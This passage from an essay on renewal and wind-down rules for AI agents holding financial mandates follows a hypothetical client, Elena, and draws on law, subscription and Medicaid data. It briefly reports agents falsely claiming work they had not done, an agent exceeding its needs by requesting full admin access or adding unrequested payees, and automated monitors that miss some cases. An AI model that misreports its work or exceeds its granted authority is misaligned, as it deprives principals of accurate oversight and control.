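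Austrian law is much stricter about directives for assisted dying, which are valid for one year. The Constitutional Court struck down the original rule in December 2024, mainly because people had to repeat the whole procedure after the year ended. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a 2026 government bill, set out a simpler renewal. A doctor would confirm that the person still has the illness, can still decide and is deciding freely. Someone who has lost capacity could not renew, and the directive would expire.

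The two rules differ because the documents have different purposes. A patient writes a refusal of treatment for the time when she can no longer speak, so letting it expire then would defeat its purpose. A directive for assisted dying depends on what the person wants now. Elena can ask whether each of her mandates was meant to outlast her capacity or depends on her continued involvement. She set up the rent payments to keep her brother safe whatever happened to her, so they should continue if she becomes incapacitated. Her agent's trading powers should not continue unchanged, because she granted them on the assumption that she would be watching.

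### Elena after a stroke

Suppose Elena has a severe stroke on 10 March 2029. She survives but cannot follow a conversation about money. Her investment mandate ends on 30 June and the rent mandate on 31 December.

If Elena has signed a durable power of attorney, her niece can act in June. The niece might renew the investment mandate for a year but forbid new purchases, so that the agent only collects dividends and pays the care home. In December the niece phones her father, confirms that he is still in the flat and renews the rent mandate. This works well if the niece is willing, careful and honest. If she is travelling in December, or if Elena never signed the document, the rent mandate lapses.

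Under the Austrian rule, the rent mandate would stay in force while Elena was unable to renew it, and her niece would not have to do anything. Her brother would be safer, but the mandate could not adapt to changes. It allows €900 a month, so if the landlord raised the rent to €950, the agent would have no authority to pay the difference.

Once the deadline is suspended, it also no longer stops the agent from acting after Elena dies. A medical directive doesn't have this problem, because a patient who has died needs no treatment, but Elena's agent could go on paying her rent for years. A mandate that continues during incapacity therefore needs a regular report from someone else that the principal is alive and still unable to decide. Elena's care home may already be signing a life certificate for her pension and could send the bank a copy, but she would still need a separate statement about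 her capacity.

The two approaches work well together. The niece renews the investment mandate with narrower powers, and the rent mandate continues without her as long as a yearly certificate arrives. If Elena recovers by the autumn, the suspension ends, and she should get a month or so to renew the rent mandate herself.

### Who certifies that Elena is incapable

Somebody has to decide that Elena is incapable before her niece can take over or the deadline can stop running. The Foundation acknowledges that who should decide is an open question. Existing laws answer it in several ways. Under the American uniform act, Elena can name the person who will decide, and if she names nobody, a physician or licensed psychologist can. According to JUSLINE's *§ 245 ABGB Beginn und Fortbestand*, an Austrian advance power of attorney takes effect once the person's loss of the relevant capacity is recorded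 in a central register. The entry gives a bank a definite date, but someone still has to judge whether the person has lost capacity.

The Foundation also suggests that software could estimate a principal's state from her presence, her responsiveness and changes in her usual behaviour. This could detect a stroke much sooner than a doctor's appointment would. But a company would be watching how Elena types and answers messages, and the software might well confuse dementia with grief, a new medicine or a new phone. If the agent made the estimate, it could decide when Elena's instructions no longer count. Software should be able to request a human assessment, but not to take away her authority.

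A doctor is probably the best default, if asked a narrow question. Austrian patients have capacity to make a directive if they can understand the reason for refusing a treatment and what the refusal means, and can decide on that basis. JUSLINE's *§ 5 PatVG Aufklärung* requires the doctor to confirm this in writing and explain why the patient judges the consequences correctly. For Elena, the doctor would ask whether she understands what the agent may do with her money and what would happen if it stopped. She might understand this for her rent but not for her investments.

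Nobody who gains from a finding that Elena is incapable should certify it. She should also be able to contest the finding quickly before an independent assessor, because a wrong one could hand control of €2 million to somebody else. The simple veto from Hu and Long's protocol doesn't help here, because a sign of life disproves a claim that she is dead but not a claim that she is incapable.

### When someone forces the renewal

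Elena can be alive, identified and fully capable, and still sign because her carer is pressuring her. She would pass both a fingerprint scan and a doctor's test of her understanding. Hu and Long concede that their protocol could flag coercion but not prevent it.

According to JUSLINE's *§ 10 PatVG Unwirksamkeit*, an Austrian advance directive has no effect if the person made it because of deception or physical or psychological pressure. A similar rule for AI mandates would help Elena only after someone discovered the pressure, and by then the agent might have spent the money.

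The most useful precaution is for someone independent to speak with Elena alone for a few minutes. A notary or bank clerk can ask the carer to leave the room before asking Elena what she wants. For renewals at home, the bank could give her a second PIN that appears to work normally but secretly alerts the bank. However, she might forget which PIN is which, and a carer who knows about such codes could demand both. If a renewal adds powers, the bank could also wait a week before putting it into effect and tell her old colleague about it in the meantime.

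Someone who wants a mandate to end has an easier task, since he only has to keep Elena from renewing it. A relative who collects her post could throw away the reminder about the pledge, and she would never know she had missed the date. The bank should send reminders to at least two people who don't live together.

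## Making renewal a considered decision

Even if nobody pressures Elena and every reminder reaches her, a renewal can go wrong in two ways. She may press "renew" without thinking, and the agent continues work she no longer wants. Or she may want to keep the agent but lose it because renewing was a nuisance. Making renewal easier reduces the second risk but can increase the first. Evidence on both risks comes from subscription services, British bank customers and programmers who work with AI agents.

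### Subscriptions that last until the card expires

A subscription usually continues every month until the customer cancels, much like a mandate with no end date. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied what happens when a payment card expires or goes missing, to find out how many subscribers still wanted what they were paying for. The customer gets a new card and typically has to give the subscription service its details. If she does nothing, the subscription ends, so for that month she faces something close to a renewal requirement.

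The three economists had records from a large American card network for 2017 to 2021. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten big services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In an ordinary month, about 2 percent of the original subscribers left. In each of two months around a card replacement, about 8 percent left. Spending on groceries and petrol through the same accounts recovered completely afterwards, so most of these people probably had not switched to another card.

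Einav and colleagues turned these departures into a measure of attention. Let *v* be what a service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. In their model it drifts over time:

*v*(this month) = *ρ* × *v*(last month) + a random change

If *ρ* is close to 1, tastes mostly persist. A fully attentive subscriber would cancel as soon as *v* fell below zero. The model's subscribers notice this only with probability *λ* in most months, but they always notice it in a month when their card changes.

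The average estimate of *λ* was 0.18. At that rate, a subscriber considers whether to continue about once every five and a half months, and 9 percent of subscribers go a whole year without doing so. The estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.50, and at the lowest, more than half of subscribers would go a year without considering it.

Inattention raised the services' revenue by 87 percent on average, compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid. The range was 14 to 230 percent. At the service with the largest effect, customers stayed for an average of 14.2 months, but would have stayed for 3.9 months if they had been fully attentive.

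Einav and colleagues then simulated a rule that made every subscriber actively choose every six months whether to continue. The rule removed 45 percent of the excess revenue. For example, a service that would have collected €100 from attentive customers would have collected €187 without the rule and about €148 with it. The simulation keeps prices and the initial group of subscribers fixed, so the real effect could be smaller. It also assumes that nobody who leaves comes back. In the data, about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back before the 25-month study period ended, and some of those subscribers had probably never meant to leave.

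This is good evidence that people end arrangements they no longer want when they are forced to decide. But the decision here required finding a new card and typing in its number. The model assumes that subscribers give this their full attention, and they might give much less to a button marked "continue".

### Forgetting and not bothering

Another possible explanation for these departures is that subscribers pay attention all the time but find it a chore to change anything. They normally have to do that chore to cancel, but when their card changes they have to do it to stay subscribed.

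Suppose the chore is worth €5 to avoid. Anna's subscription is worth €2 a month less to her than its price, but she keeps paying because cancelling isn't worth €5 of trouble. Ben's is worth €2 more than its price. When his card expires he lets it go, because a €2 gain isn't worth €5 of trouble either. (The model's customers look only one month ahead. A more patient Ben would renew.)

Einav and colleagues estimated this *switching-cost* model on the same data. In the model, the extra revenue averages 120 percent, and cancelling by default every six months removes 48 percent of it. The two models make similar predictions about revenue but differ on whether customers are better off. If people leave because the new card made them notice, a forced decision helps them. If they leave because of the chore, some are losing a service they valued, like Ben, and everyone who stays has to do the chore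 at every renewal. In that case, it would be kinder to make cancelling easier than to force everyone to decide.

The data can't show which model is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. The switching-cost model requires some implausible numbers. For three of the ten services, the chore would have to cost at least three times what a new subscriber typically gained from the service in a month.

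Elena is likely to have both problems. She may forget that the agent pays the research project, and she may put off renewing the rent mandate because the bank's website is tedious. A deadline helps with the first but makes the second worse, so renewing should take her as little effort as possible, apart from thinking about whether to renew.

Some people also need more help than others. Customers who had taken a cash advance on their card, an expensive way to borrow that economists take as a sign of low financial sophistication, were less attentive to their subscriptions than other customers. A designer who tests a renewal form only on careful people will overestimate how well it works.

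### Ninety days in British open banking

Renewal can take effort without making people reconsider their decision, as Britain's old open banking rule shows. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wanted the 90-day identity check to make customers "reassess whether they still wish to consent", according to guidance reproduced in *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, a paper by Open Banking Limited, which traded as OBIE. The check required a customer to prove her identity to her bank with two separate credentials. If a service drew on accounts at three banks, she had to do this three times. She could do it all without looking at what the service had been doing with her data.

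Services lost many customers at the 90-day mark, but estimates vary more widely than the 20 to 40 percent that Finextra reported. TrueLayer's *Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* puts the average loss at many businesses above 50 percent. One firm in Open Banking Limited's paper lost about 13 percent of its active customers every 90 days, which would leave it with 57 percent of them after a year. All these figures come from firms that the rule hurt, or from their representatives. They are probably right that the losses were large, but they had an incentive to report the worst cases.

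One provider's figures are more informative because they also cover what customers did next. Ghela Boskovich, the head of the European arm of a lobby group for such firms, published them in The Paypers. For every 1,000 of the provider's customers, they work out as follows:

| What customers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Renewed at day 90 | 269 |
| Reconnected later, after an interruption | 404 |
| Did not renew, but logged in again after day 90 | at least 164 |
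| Did not renew or log in again | at most 163 |

The 327 customers in the last two rows are the 32.7 percent that the provider lost. Boskovich infers that those who logged in again still wanted the service, and blames the lapses on the trouble of re-authentication and faults in the banks' systems. Some of them may have logged in only to see why the service had stopped, or to close their account. Even so, at least half of the lapses seem to have affected people who were still interested. The second row is almost as bad, because most of the customers the provider kept had an interruption first and had to set the service up again from scratch.

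An interruption matters little if the service only draws charts of someone's spending. Open Banking Limited's paper also describes cases where it matters more, such as a business whose accountant needs its bank data to file a tax return on time, or a customer who relies on a service to move money between accounts before an overdraft fee is due. Elena's brother depends on uninterrupted service too, because his landlord will not wait for her to find her password.

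Under the FCA's *PS21/19* (2021), a reconfirmation replaced this check in November 2021. It requires only that the customer pick "yes" or "no" every 90 days, according to Finextra's *FCA’s amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*. The change was not complete, because banks could choose whether to drop the old check, according to Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS*.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, had instead asked to keep the identity check but lengthen the interval to six months or a year. Between checks, the bank would have sent reminders every 90 days with the terms of the access and instructions for ending it. The panel accepted that checks every 90 days were too cumbersome for many people, but thought that some friction was desirable and that consent should not become a box to tick. It also valued the fact that access lapsed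 without renewal, because this protected people who had stopped using a service or were not at ease with technology.

The panel's proposal seems better suited to an AI agent than the one the FCA adopted. The FCA's yes-or-no question every 90 days saves customers the trouble of logging in, but gives them no particular reason to think before answering. That may be acceptable for reading account data, but Elena's agent can spend her money.

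The effect of the change is unclear. According to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report 4* (2023), 10 to 11 percent of British consumers who use digital services were active users of open banking, up from 7 to 8 percent in December 2021. The company's *OBL Impact Report 7* (2025) counts 13.3 million active users in March 2025. These totals include people who use open banking only for payments, which the 90-day rule did not affect. Use of data services alone rose to 7.2 percent after several months of limited growth, and the company suggests that a new Apple Wallet feature may have helped.

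These figures don't show what share of customers pick "yes", or what share would have picked "no" after a closer look. Without those shares, nobody can tell whether the customers who stayed wanted the service. The FCA will soon need to know this because it is planning rules for AI agents in finance that cover delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The 90-day "yes" is the model it already has.

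### Approving commands without reading them

The best evidence that people approve things too easily comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer. It used to ask permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the requests.

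That figure alone proves little, since a careful reader would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check, which reads each command and blocks those that look destructive or hard to undo, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that the check had allowed.

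Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. People usually call this decline *approval fatigue*. Some of it could have another cause, since testers who get through 50 requests may be people who click quickly anyway.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer with years of work on her machine would surely refuse more than 13.6 percent, but she would have to be much more careful to match the automated check.

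People also tire of requests and switch them off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands typed into the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. If Elena's bank asks her too often, she will look for a setting that renews everything automatically.

But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. These are broadly the same people who approve nearly every command. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and the programmer usually has an opinion about how to do it. Little work is lost if she rejects it, because nothing has started yet. The rejections show that these users are willing to refuse when the question interests them. They don't show that people catch dangerous plans, since many probably mean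 only "do it another way".

### From single commands to a whole mandate

Yearly renewals, like permission requests, risk being approved out of habit. Most mandates will be fine at most renewals, so Elena will get used to saying yes, and the one form she should reject may look much like the others.

In other respects she is better placed than the testers. She would face one or two forms a year and could choose a quiet morning for them, while the testers faced dozens of requests in an afternoon, each interrupting something they wanted to finish. The fall from 17 to 5 percent gives some support to the term-length model's assumption that more frequent reviews catch less. But it took place within a single session, so we cannot use it to estimate how much worse a quarterly review is than a yearly one.

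However, the testers stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Asking Elena less often will therefore not be enough if people answer the question without examining it.

An automated check can help with only part of the renewal decision. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a person asked Claude to set up an account that could read billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the check caught the mismatch. A similar check could stop Elena's agent from asking her bank for general power over an account when it needs only to pay the rent. A machine can test whether the agent stays within its mandate, but Elena has to decide whether it should have one at all, because the payment records don't show whether she still believes in the research project.

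### What a good review needs

The bank should schedule few reviews, so that there is time to do each one properly. One a year for each mandate is a reasonable start, with extra ones when something important changes. The bank should also keep the procedure easy, so that Elena's effort goes into the decision. She should prove her identity once, with her signing device, and then have several weeks to finish the form, with her answers saved if she stops halfway. The bank should not let her choose automatic renewal for future years.

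The information in front of her should come from somewhere other than the agent. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints about AI agents from Reddit. In 17.3 percent of them, the agent had told its user something false, most often by reporting work it hadn't done. The figure is a share of complaints, mostly from programmers, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport in general. But it is a good reason not to rely solely on an agent's account of its own year.

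Elena's bank already holds most of what she needs and can add it up without an AI system. It should organize the information for her rather than just print the whole statement. Mittal and colleagues argue that raw logs are cumbersome because they list what happened without relating it to what the user asked for. They would arrange the record by the user's goals and support it with evidence from the system itself. Elena would get a page showing the total for each purpose beside last year's, along with any new payees or types of transaction. The agent may well have a good explanation for an odd figure, but she should see it only after she has answered the questions, so that it doesn't determine her answers.

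The questions should be specific. A general one, such as "Are you happy with your agent?", relies on what Elena happens to remember. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types of failure in the study. Each participant then read short scenarios about five of the types, and all 23 had happened to at least one participant. Of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter their users, 13 had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice.

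Elena will therefore do better with "Did you ask for this new payee?" than with a request for comments. The authority lease's questions about purpose and permissions are a good basis if each includes a figure or a name from the bank's records. At least some should need an answer in words or numbers, because it is too easy to tick "yes" all the way down a page. The aim is to get her to think about the agent, so she should be free to look things up. Otherwise, her brother could lose his flat because she couldn't remember a figure.

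If Elena skips part of the form, the agent should keep less power than it had before. Software usually continues everything by default, which turns a hurried renewal into a full one. Ending everything would be too harsh, as the lost open banking customers show. A middle course is to set a narrower fallback for each power when she first grants the mandate, and to apply it unless she chooses the wider power again. Powers that the agent has not used all year should normally end. Einav and colleagues similarly suggest that companies might have to get an active renewal from customers whose accounts are dormant. But a power to pay for emergency repairs may be valuable because it is rarely needed, so the form should state what would stop working if a power ended.

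Between reviews, an automated check should compare every action with the mandate. The bank or another independent company should run it, under limits that the agent can't change. Claude Code's check stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Elena's check could similarly pause new trades and ask her for an early review. She would then hear from the bank only when something was wrong, so she would have more reason to read the message.

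Such a check misses things too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's check with artificial cases that were deliberately hard, and after improvements it still missed 7 percent. Anyone who wanted to rob Elena would also choose hard cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

### Elena renews her investment mandate

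Suppose Elena's investment mandate ends on 30 June 2028. In late May, her bank sends her a form it compiled from its own records. She fills it in at home.

| Question | What the bank's records show | Elena's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do you want this agent to do for you? | *(The bank prints the purpose she signed in 2027 on the next page.)* | Look after my savings and send me €4,000 a month |
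| Is this about as much trading as you expected? | 63 trades, which cost €4,100. The year before: 22 trades, €1,300 | No. I'd like fewer than 30 |
| Did you ask for each new payee? | One, added in February: a market data service, €1,900 a year | No. I've never heard of it |
| Will you need a large sum in the coming year? | No large withdrawal planned | Yes, €60,000 for the roof |
| What would happen if the agent stopped on 30 June? | Your monthly €4,000 would stop. Your investments would stay where they are | I could manage on my pension until the autumn |

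She then goes through the agent's powers one at a time. The third column shows what the agent may do if she leaves a line empty.

| Power | Use in the past year | If left empty | Elena's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to her own current account | €4,000 a month | Continues at €4,000 | *(empty)* |
| Buy and sell funds | 63 trades of up to €50,000 | Up to €10,000 a trade | Up to €50,000 a trade, 30 trades a year |
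| Add new payees | Once | Ends | *(empty)* |
| Borrow against the investments | Never | Ends | *(empty)* |

Elena now reads the agent's comments for the first time. It bought the market data to trade more often, and it argues that the extra trades covered their cost. She looks at the bank's figures for the value of her savings and isn't convinced. She cancels the subscription and uses her signing device to renew the mandate until 30 June 2029. The bank sends her a one-page summary of the new powers, and the agent can no longer add payees or borrow.

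The whole process takes her perhaps half an hour. If she had only had a button marked "renew", she would have kept an agent that trades three times as often as before and signs contracts in her name, and she might not have noticed either for another year. Leaving the last two lines of the form blank was enough to remove the agent's riskiest powers.

Her form for the rent can be much shorter. It needs the landlord's name, the amount, the twelve payments, and a question about whether she has spoken to her brother since the last renewal. The form for the pledge should start with the facts the project confirms before each instalment, because the payments will look the same every year even if the research has changed completely.

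### Signs of a rubber stamp

A bank or regulator checking whether reviews like this work across thousands of customers will find the renewal rate a poor guide. If 90 percent of mandates continue, those customers may have thought about the decision and been satisfied, or they may have renewed without reading the form.

Open Banking Limited's paper on the 90-day rule proposed to count three outcomes separately: customers who renewed, customers who were overdue, and customers who deliberately cancelled when they got the reminder. For AI agents it would help to split the renewals as well, into those with and without changes, and to follow up the customers who missed the date. Here are invented results for two banks, each with 1,000 mandates due for renewal:

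| Outcome | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed without changes | 890 | 610 |
| Renewed with different powers or instructions | 10 | 290 |
| Ended deliberately | 5 | 45 |
| Missed the date | 95 | 55 |
| Missed the date, then asked for the agent back within two months | 60 | 20 |

Both banks have a renewal rate of 90 percent. At Bank A, almost no customers change or end anything, and most customers who miss the renewal date want their agent back. Bank A has both unconsidered renewals and unwanted lapses, probably because its form is tedious to reach and easy to approve. Bank B's customers make far more changes and have a third as many unwanted lapses.

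These counts still don't show whether customers would catch a real problem. To test that, a bank could plant an error, as in Anthropic's experiment. Customers would agree in advance to receive an occasional practice form that looks like the real one but includes, for example, a payee that doesn't exist. The bank would tell them about it afterwards, and their answers would have no consequences.

Suppose 24 of 200 customers at Bank A notice the false payee, and 150 of 200 at Bank B. Those shares, 12 and 75 percent, are rough estimates of the chance that a review catches a stale mandate, which is an input to the term-length model. With yearly reviews, an unwanted mandate would last nearly eight years on average at Bank A and ten months at Bank B. The true figures would differ, because noticing a strange name is not the same as realising that one has lost interest in a cause. But a bank with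 a share near 12 percent should rewrite its form before sending out more copies.

Quick decisions are another warning sign. If most customers finish a two-page form in nine seconds, they haven't read it. A long time is weaker evidence that they have, since a customer may have left the page open while doing something else. Banks can also look at how many people revoke a mandate within a few weeks of renewing it, since an early revocation suggests that the customer only thought about the decision afterwards.

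Any of these measures can mislead once a bank's reputation depends on it. A bank that wants to report more changes can add a trivial question to the form, such as what colour the monthly summary should be. The planted-error test is the hardest to fake, as long as somebody outside the bank designs it and the staff don't know which forms contain an error.

Averages don't help with a single customer, so Elena's bank can only compare her renewals with her own earlier ones. If she changed something in each of her first four renewals and then returns three blank forms in a row, she may be content, or she may no longer be able to follow the questions. Someone from the branch should phone her before the next renewal is due.

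## Planning for a mandate that nobody renews

Some mandates will expire without being renewed, however good the form and the reminders are. If Elena's does, her bank usually won't know why at the time, so it needs instructions that make sense whether she has died, fallen ill or forgotten. She has to give them when she grants the mandate, because she may not be able to later.

### Stopping at once or carrying on

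A system "fails closed" if it stops when it cannot confirm its permission, and "fails open" if it carries on. The Decentralized Identity Foundation would make stopping the default. It accepts exceptions for emergency access, for safety-critical systems and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, but somebody must design and justify each exception in advance.

The rent is a good candidate for an exception. Suppose that a missed payment makes Elena's brother lose his flat, a loss she values at €5,000, and that an unwanted payment wastes €900. Let *w* be the chance that she still wants the rent paid. Stopping costs *w* × €5,000 on average, and paying costs (1 − *w*) × €900. Paying is better when *w* is above 900/5,900, or about 15 percent.

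With a speculative trade, by contrast, skipping one that Elena wanted might cost her €20 in expected profit, while making one she didn't want might lose her €500. The agent should trade only if *w*, the probability that she wants the trade, is above 500/520, or 96 percent, and nobody can be that sure after a missed renewal.

Payments that continue after a lapse, even rent, need their own end date. They should not simply run until someone objects, because the people who might object may not know that the agent exists. If the bank had to commit to six months of rent at once, the unwanted payments could reach €5,400 and the threshold would rise to 52 percent. Each month of silence also makes it less likely that Elena is alive and content with the arrangement.

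### What happened when Medicaid renewals resumed

The US has tried both approaches in Medicaid, its public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. During the pandemic, states kept almost everyone enrolled without checking whether they still qualified. Enrolment in Medicaid and a related children's programme rose from 71 million to 94 million. From April 2023, states had to check everybody again, and people who didn't complete the process lost their cover.

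Tolbert and Corallo (2024) added up the results for KFF, a health policy research organisation, in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*. States renewed Medicaid cover for more than 56 million people and ended it for more than 25 million. About 17 million of those who lost cover (69 percent) lost it for procedural reasons, typically an unfinished renewal. They made up roughly a fifth of everyone whose case the states decided.

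Not all of the 17 million were still entitled to the cover they lost. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* points out that states made no decision about these people's eligibility, so nobody knows how many still qualified. Some had probably found a job with insurance and ignored the letter, and others later re-enrolled. *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* reports that the median state ended cover for the equivalent of 26.6 percent of its earlier enrolment in about a year, but the median net fall was only 14.0 percent, after counting new and returning members.

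A temporary loss can still do harm. *Medicaid Unwinding Experiences in Dual-Eligible Older Adults* reports a national survey of older people with low incomes. Those who had recently lost Medicaid were more likely to say that cost made it difficult to get care, and many respondents didn't recall any message about having to renew. The study also cites a KFF survey in which people who received no information were nearly 50 percentage points less likely to have completed a renewal. Neither survey can show how much of these differences the lapse or the lack of information caused, but both results are what we would expect if many lapses were unwanted.

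People who did get the letter often got stuck later. In an interview with Steinzor (2026) in *FAQ*, SriVani Ganti of mPulse, a company that helps health plans communicate with their members, lists confusing websites, shifting deadlines and official jargon as obstacles. Gig workers had particular trouble because their pay records didn't fit the states' templates.

A bank with a new renewal system for AI agents could run its first round of renewals with no lapses for essential payments, and count how many customers would have lost them. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, reports a similar arrangement for new federal work requirements, under which states may test their systems until 30 June 2027 without removing otherwise eligible people for failing to comply.

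### Renewing from existing records

States can also renew Medicaid coverage without asking the member for anything. In an *ex parte* renewal, the state checks data it already has, such as wage records, and extends coverage if the data show the member still qualifies. These renewals made up 61 percent of those Tolbert and Corallo counted.

It became more common as the process went on. Corallo and Tolbert (2024), in *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*, compare the first month of each state's checks with the twelfth:

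| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic share of renewals | 51% | 70% |
| People who lost cover, as a share of those due for renewal | 38% | 23% |
| Procedural share of those losses | 74% | 66% |

The share of everyone due for renewal who lost cover for procedural reasons, found by multiplying the last two rows, fell from about 28 percent to 15 percent. The last row alone seems to show little progress because it is a share of a shrinking total.

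Automatic renewal probably explains some of the improvement, but other things changed too. Some states dealt first with the people least likely to qualify, which made the early months look worse. States also improved their outreach, and federal officials took action against 29 states that were not following the rules on automatic renewal. Differences between states also suggest that automatic renewal helped, but they don't prove it. North Carolina renewed at least 90 percent of its renewals automatically and ended cover for fewer than 20 percent of people, while Texas renewed at most 11 percent automatically and ended cover for more than half. But Pennsylvania also renewed very few people automatically, and it isn't among the five states that ended cover for more than half.

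Medicaid eligibility depends mostly on income, age and household, which a state can look up. The same treatment is harder to justify for AI agents, because a bank's payment records don't show whether Elena is alive and still wants the agent to act.

Wrongly renewing Elena's investment mandate is also a different kind of mistake from wrongly renewing someone's Medicaid. The Medicaid mistake makes the state pay for insurance that the person was not entitled to, while the bank's mistake leaves a program with power over her savings and nobody in charge of it.

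The bank could still use records to fill in most of the renewal form, so that Elena doesn't have to look up the landlord's account number, and to justify a few more months of an essential payment after a lapse. If the landlord confirms that her brother still lives in the flat, and the rent hasn't changed, the bank has a reason to pay for another quarter. It should not do this twice in a row, it should rely on facts from someone other than the agent, and it should not call the extension a renewal.

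### Companies that lose their last owner

American company law sets a deadline for a similar situation. If the only *member* (owner) of a limited liability company (LLC) dies, her heirs normally receive her right to the profits but do not automatically become members, so the company has no members. Iowa Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2026), which follows a uniform act that many states have adopted, dissolves such a company unless, within 90 days, the holders of most of the profit rights agree to admit somebody and that person joins. Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* sets the same period, and New York allows 180 days.

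The time limit runs from when the company loses its last member, even if nobody has noticed. A dissolved company still exists, because it has to wind up its affairs by collecting what it is owed, paying its debts and distributing the rest.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, thinks that software could run an LLC that has no members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes how a founder would set this up. She creates the company and gives it an operating agreement (the internal contract that governs an LLC) that requires it to follow a program's decisions. She then transfers the program to the company and leaves.

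Bayern argues that the 90-day rule need not block this plan, because it is only a default that the operating agreement can change. Even if the company did dissolve, the winding-up could last for years, and a program could carry it out. A founder could also create two companies, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Each would always have a member, so the 90 days would never begin.

Matthew Scherer, a critic of the idea, objects that New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons" and that courts would reject a company with no members as absurd. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the sections that say when a company ends, and that several states already let companies exist for a time with no members. Bayern's reading of the text is stronger, because if the law allows a company 90 days without members, a company can exist without them. It is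 harder to predict whether a judge would let one run for decades. In Iowa, a court can dissolve a company for unlawful activity only if a member applies, and this one would have none. A state official could still dissolve it administratively.

A renewal requirement with the same gaps would be easy to avoid. The company that supplies Elena's agent could write a ten-year grace period into its standard terms, or two companies could agree to renew each other's agents. The rules should therefore set a maximum grace period that no contract can extend, allow only living people to renew an agent's authority, and set a separate final date for the wind-down.

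Some agents may end up with no traceable owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would often give such an agent to the first party that gains access to it and takes custody, and would offer a bounty if nobody thought the agent worth claiming. That may work for one of Fagan's examples, an automated newsletter that keeps publishing after the record of its owner is lost. It would be a bad rule for an agent with access to €2 million, because thieves would try to claim it first. Elena's money always belongs to her or her heirs, and she can avoid the problem by naming a *custodian*, a person who supervises the wind-down and receives the agent's records.

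### Six months to wind down Elena's agent

An executor's job is a good guide to what an agent should do after its mandate lapses. She collects the dead person's property, pays the debts and taxes, hands over what is left and accounts for all of it. She shouldn't start new ventures with the money. The Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, generally lets her carry on the dead person's unincorporated business for up to four months if that preserves its value, which gives her time to sell it or close it properly.

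An agent's powers can shrink in steps in the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents that behave unusually. Software checks each of an agent's actions against a machine-readable legal document, and narrows what the agent may do before the agent has broken any rule. An agent's powers can also be narrowed this way when Elena does not reply.

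Suppose her investment and rent mandates both end on 30 June 2031 and she hasn't replied. She has named her accountant as custodian because he knows her finances and will not inherit from her.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who supervises | How Elena can restore its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reminders**, 1–30 June | Everything in the two mandates | Elena | Complete the usual form |
| **Grace period**, 1–21 July | Pay the rent and Elena's monthly €4,000, complete trades it has already placed, and extend expiring deposits by up to a month. No fund purchases, new payees or borrowing | A bank clerk | Complete the usual form. Full powers return the same day |
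| **No new commitments**, 22 July–31 August | Make the same two payments, and sell funds only to cover them. Money from expiring deposits stays in the account | The clerk, who sends the accountant a list of payments | Complete the form and speak to the clerk |
| **Essential payments only**, 1 September–30 November | Make the same two payments from cash set aside | The accountant, who can stop either payment | The same for the rent. Investing needs a new mandate |
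| **Final account**, 1–31 December | Make the last two payments and list everything unfinished | The accountant | The same as in the autumn |
| **Closure**, end of 31 December | Nothing | The accountant, who confirms it with the bank | Sign new mandates |

The bank sends reminders on 1, 15 and 25 June to Elena and two other people she has chosen. The clerk starts phoning on 1 July. If Elena merely forgot, the three weeks of grace should be enough for her to renew the mandate, and she will have lost only some trades.

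Her €4,000 a month can safely continue, since it goes to her own current account. If she is alive, she may need it for a care home, and if she has died, it remains part of her estate. By the end of August, the agent sells enough funds to cover both payments through December (4 × €4,900 = €19,600). After that, the agent no longer needs power to trade.

On 1 September the bank writes to tell Elena's brother that December's rent payment will be the last. He then has four months to find other help, such as housing benefit or a loan from his daughter. Elena has to authorise this letter in advance, because a bank can't normally discuss her affairs with him. If she died before the lapse, the six extra rent payments cost her estate at most €5,400, and less if the accountant finds out and stops them. Once the bank has proof of her death, it should stop following the timetable and ask whoever administers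 the estate what to pay.

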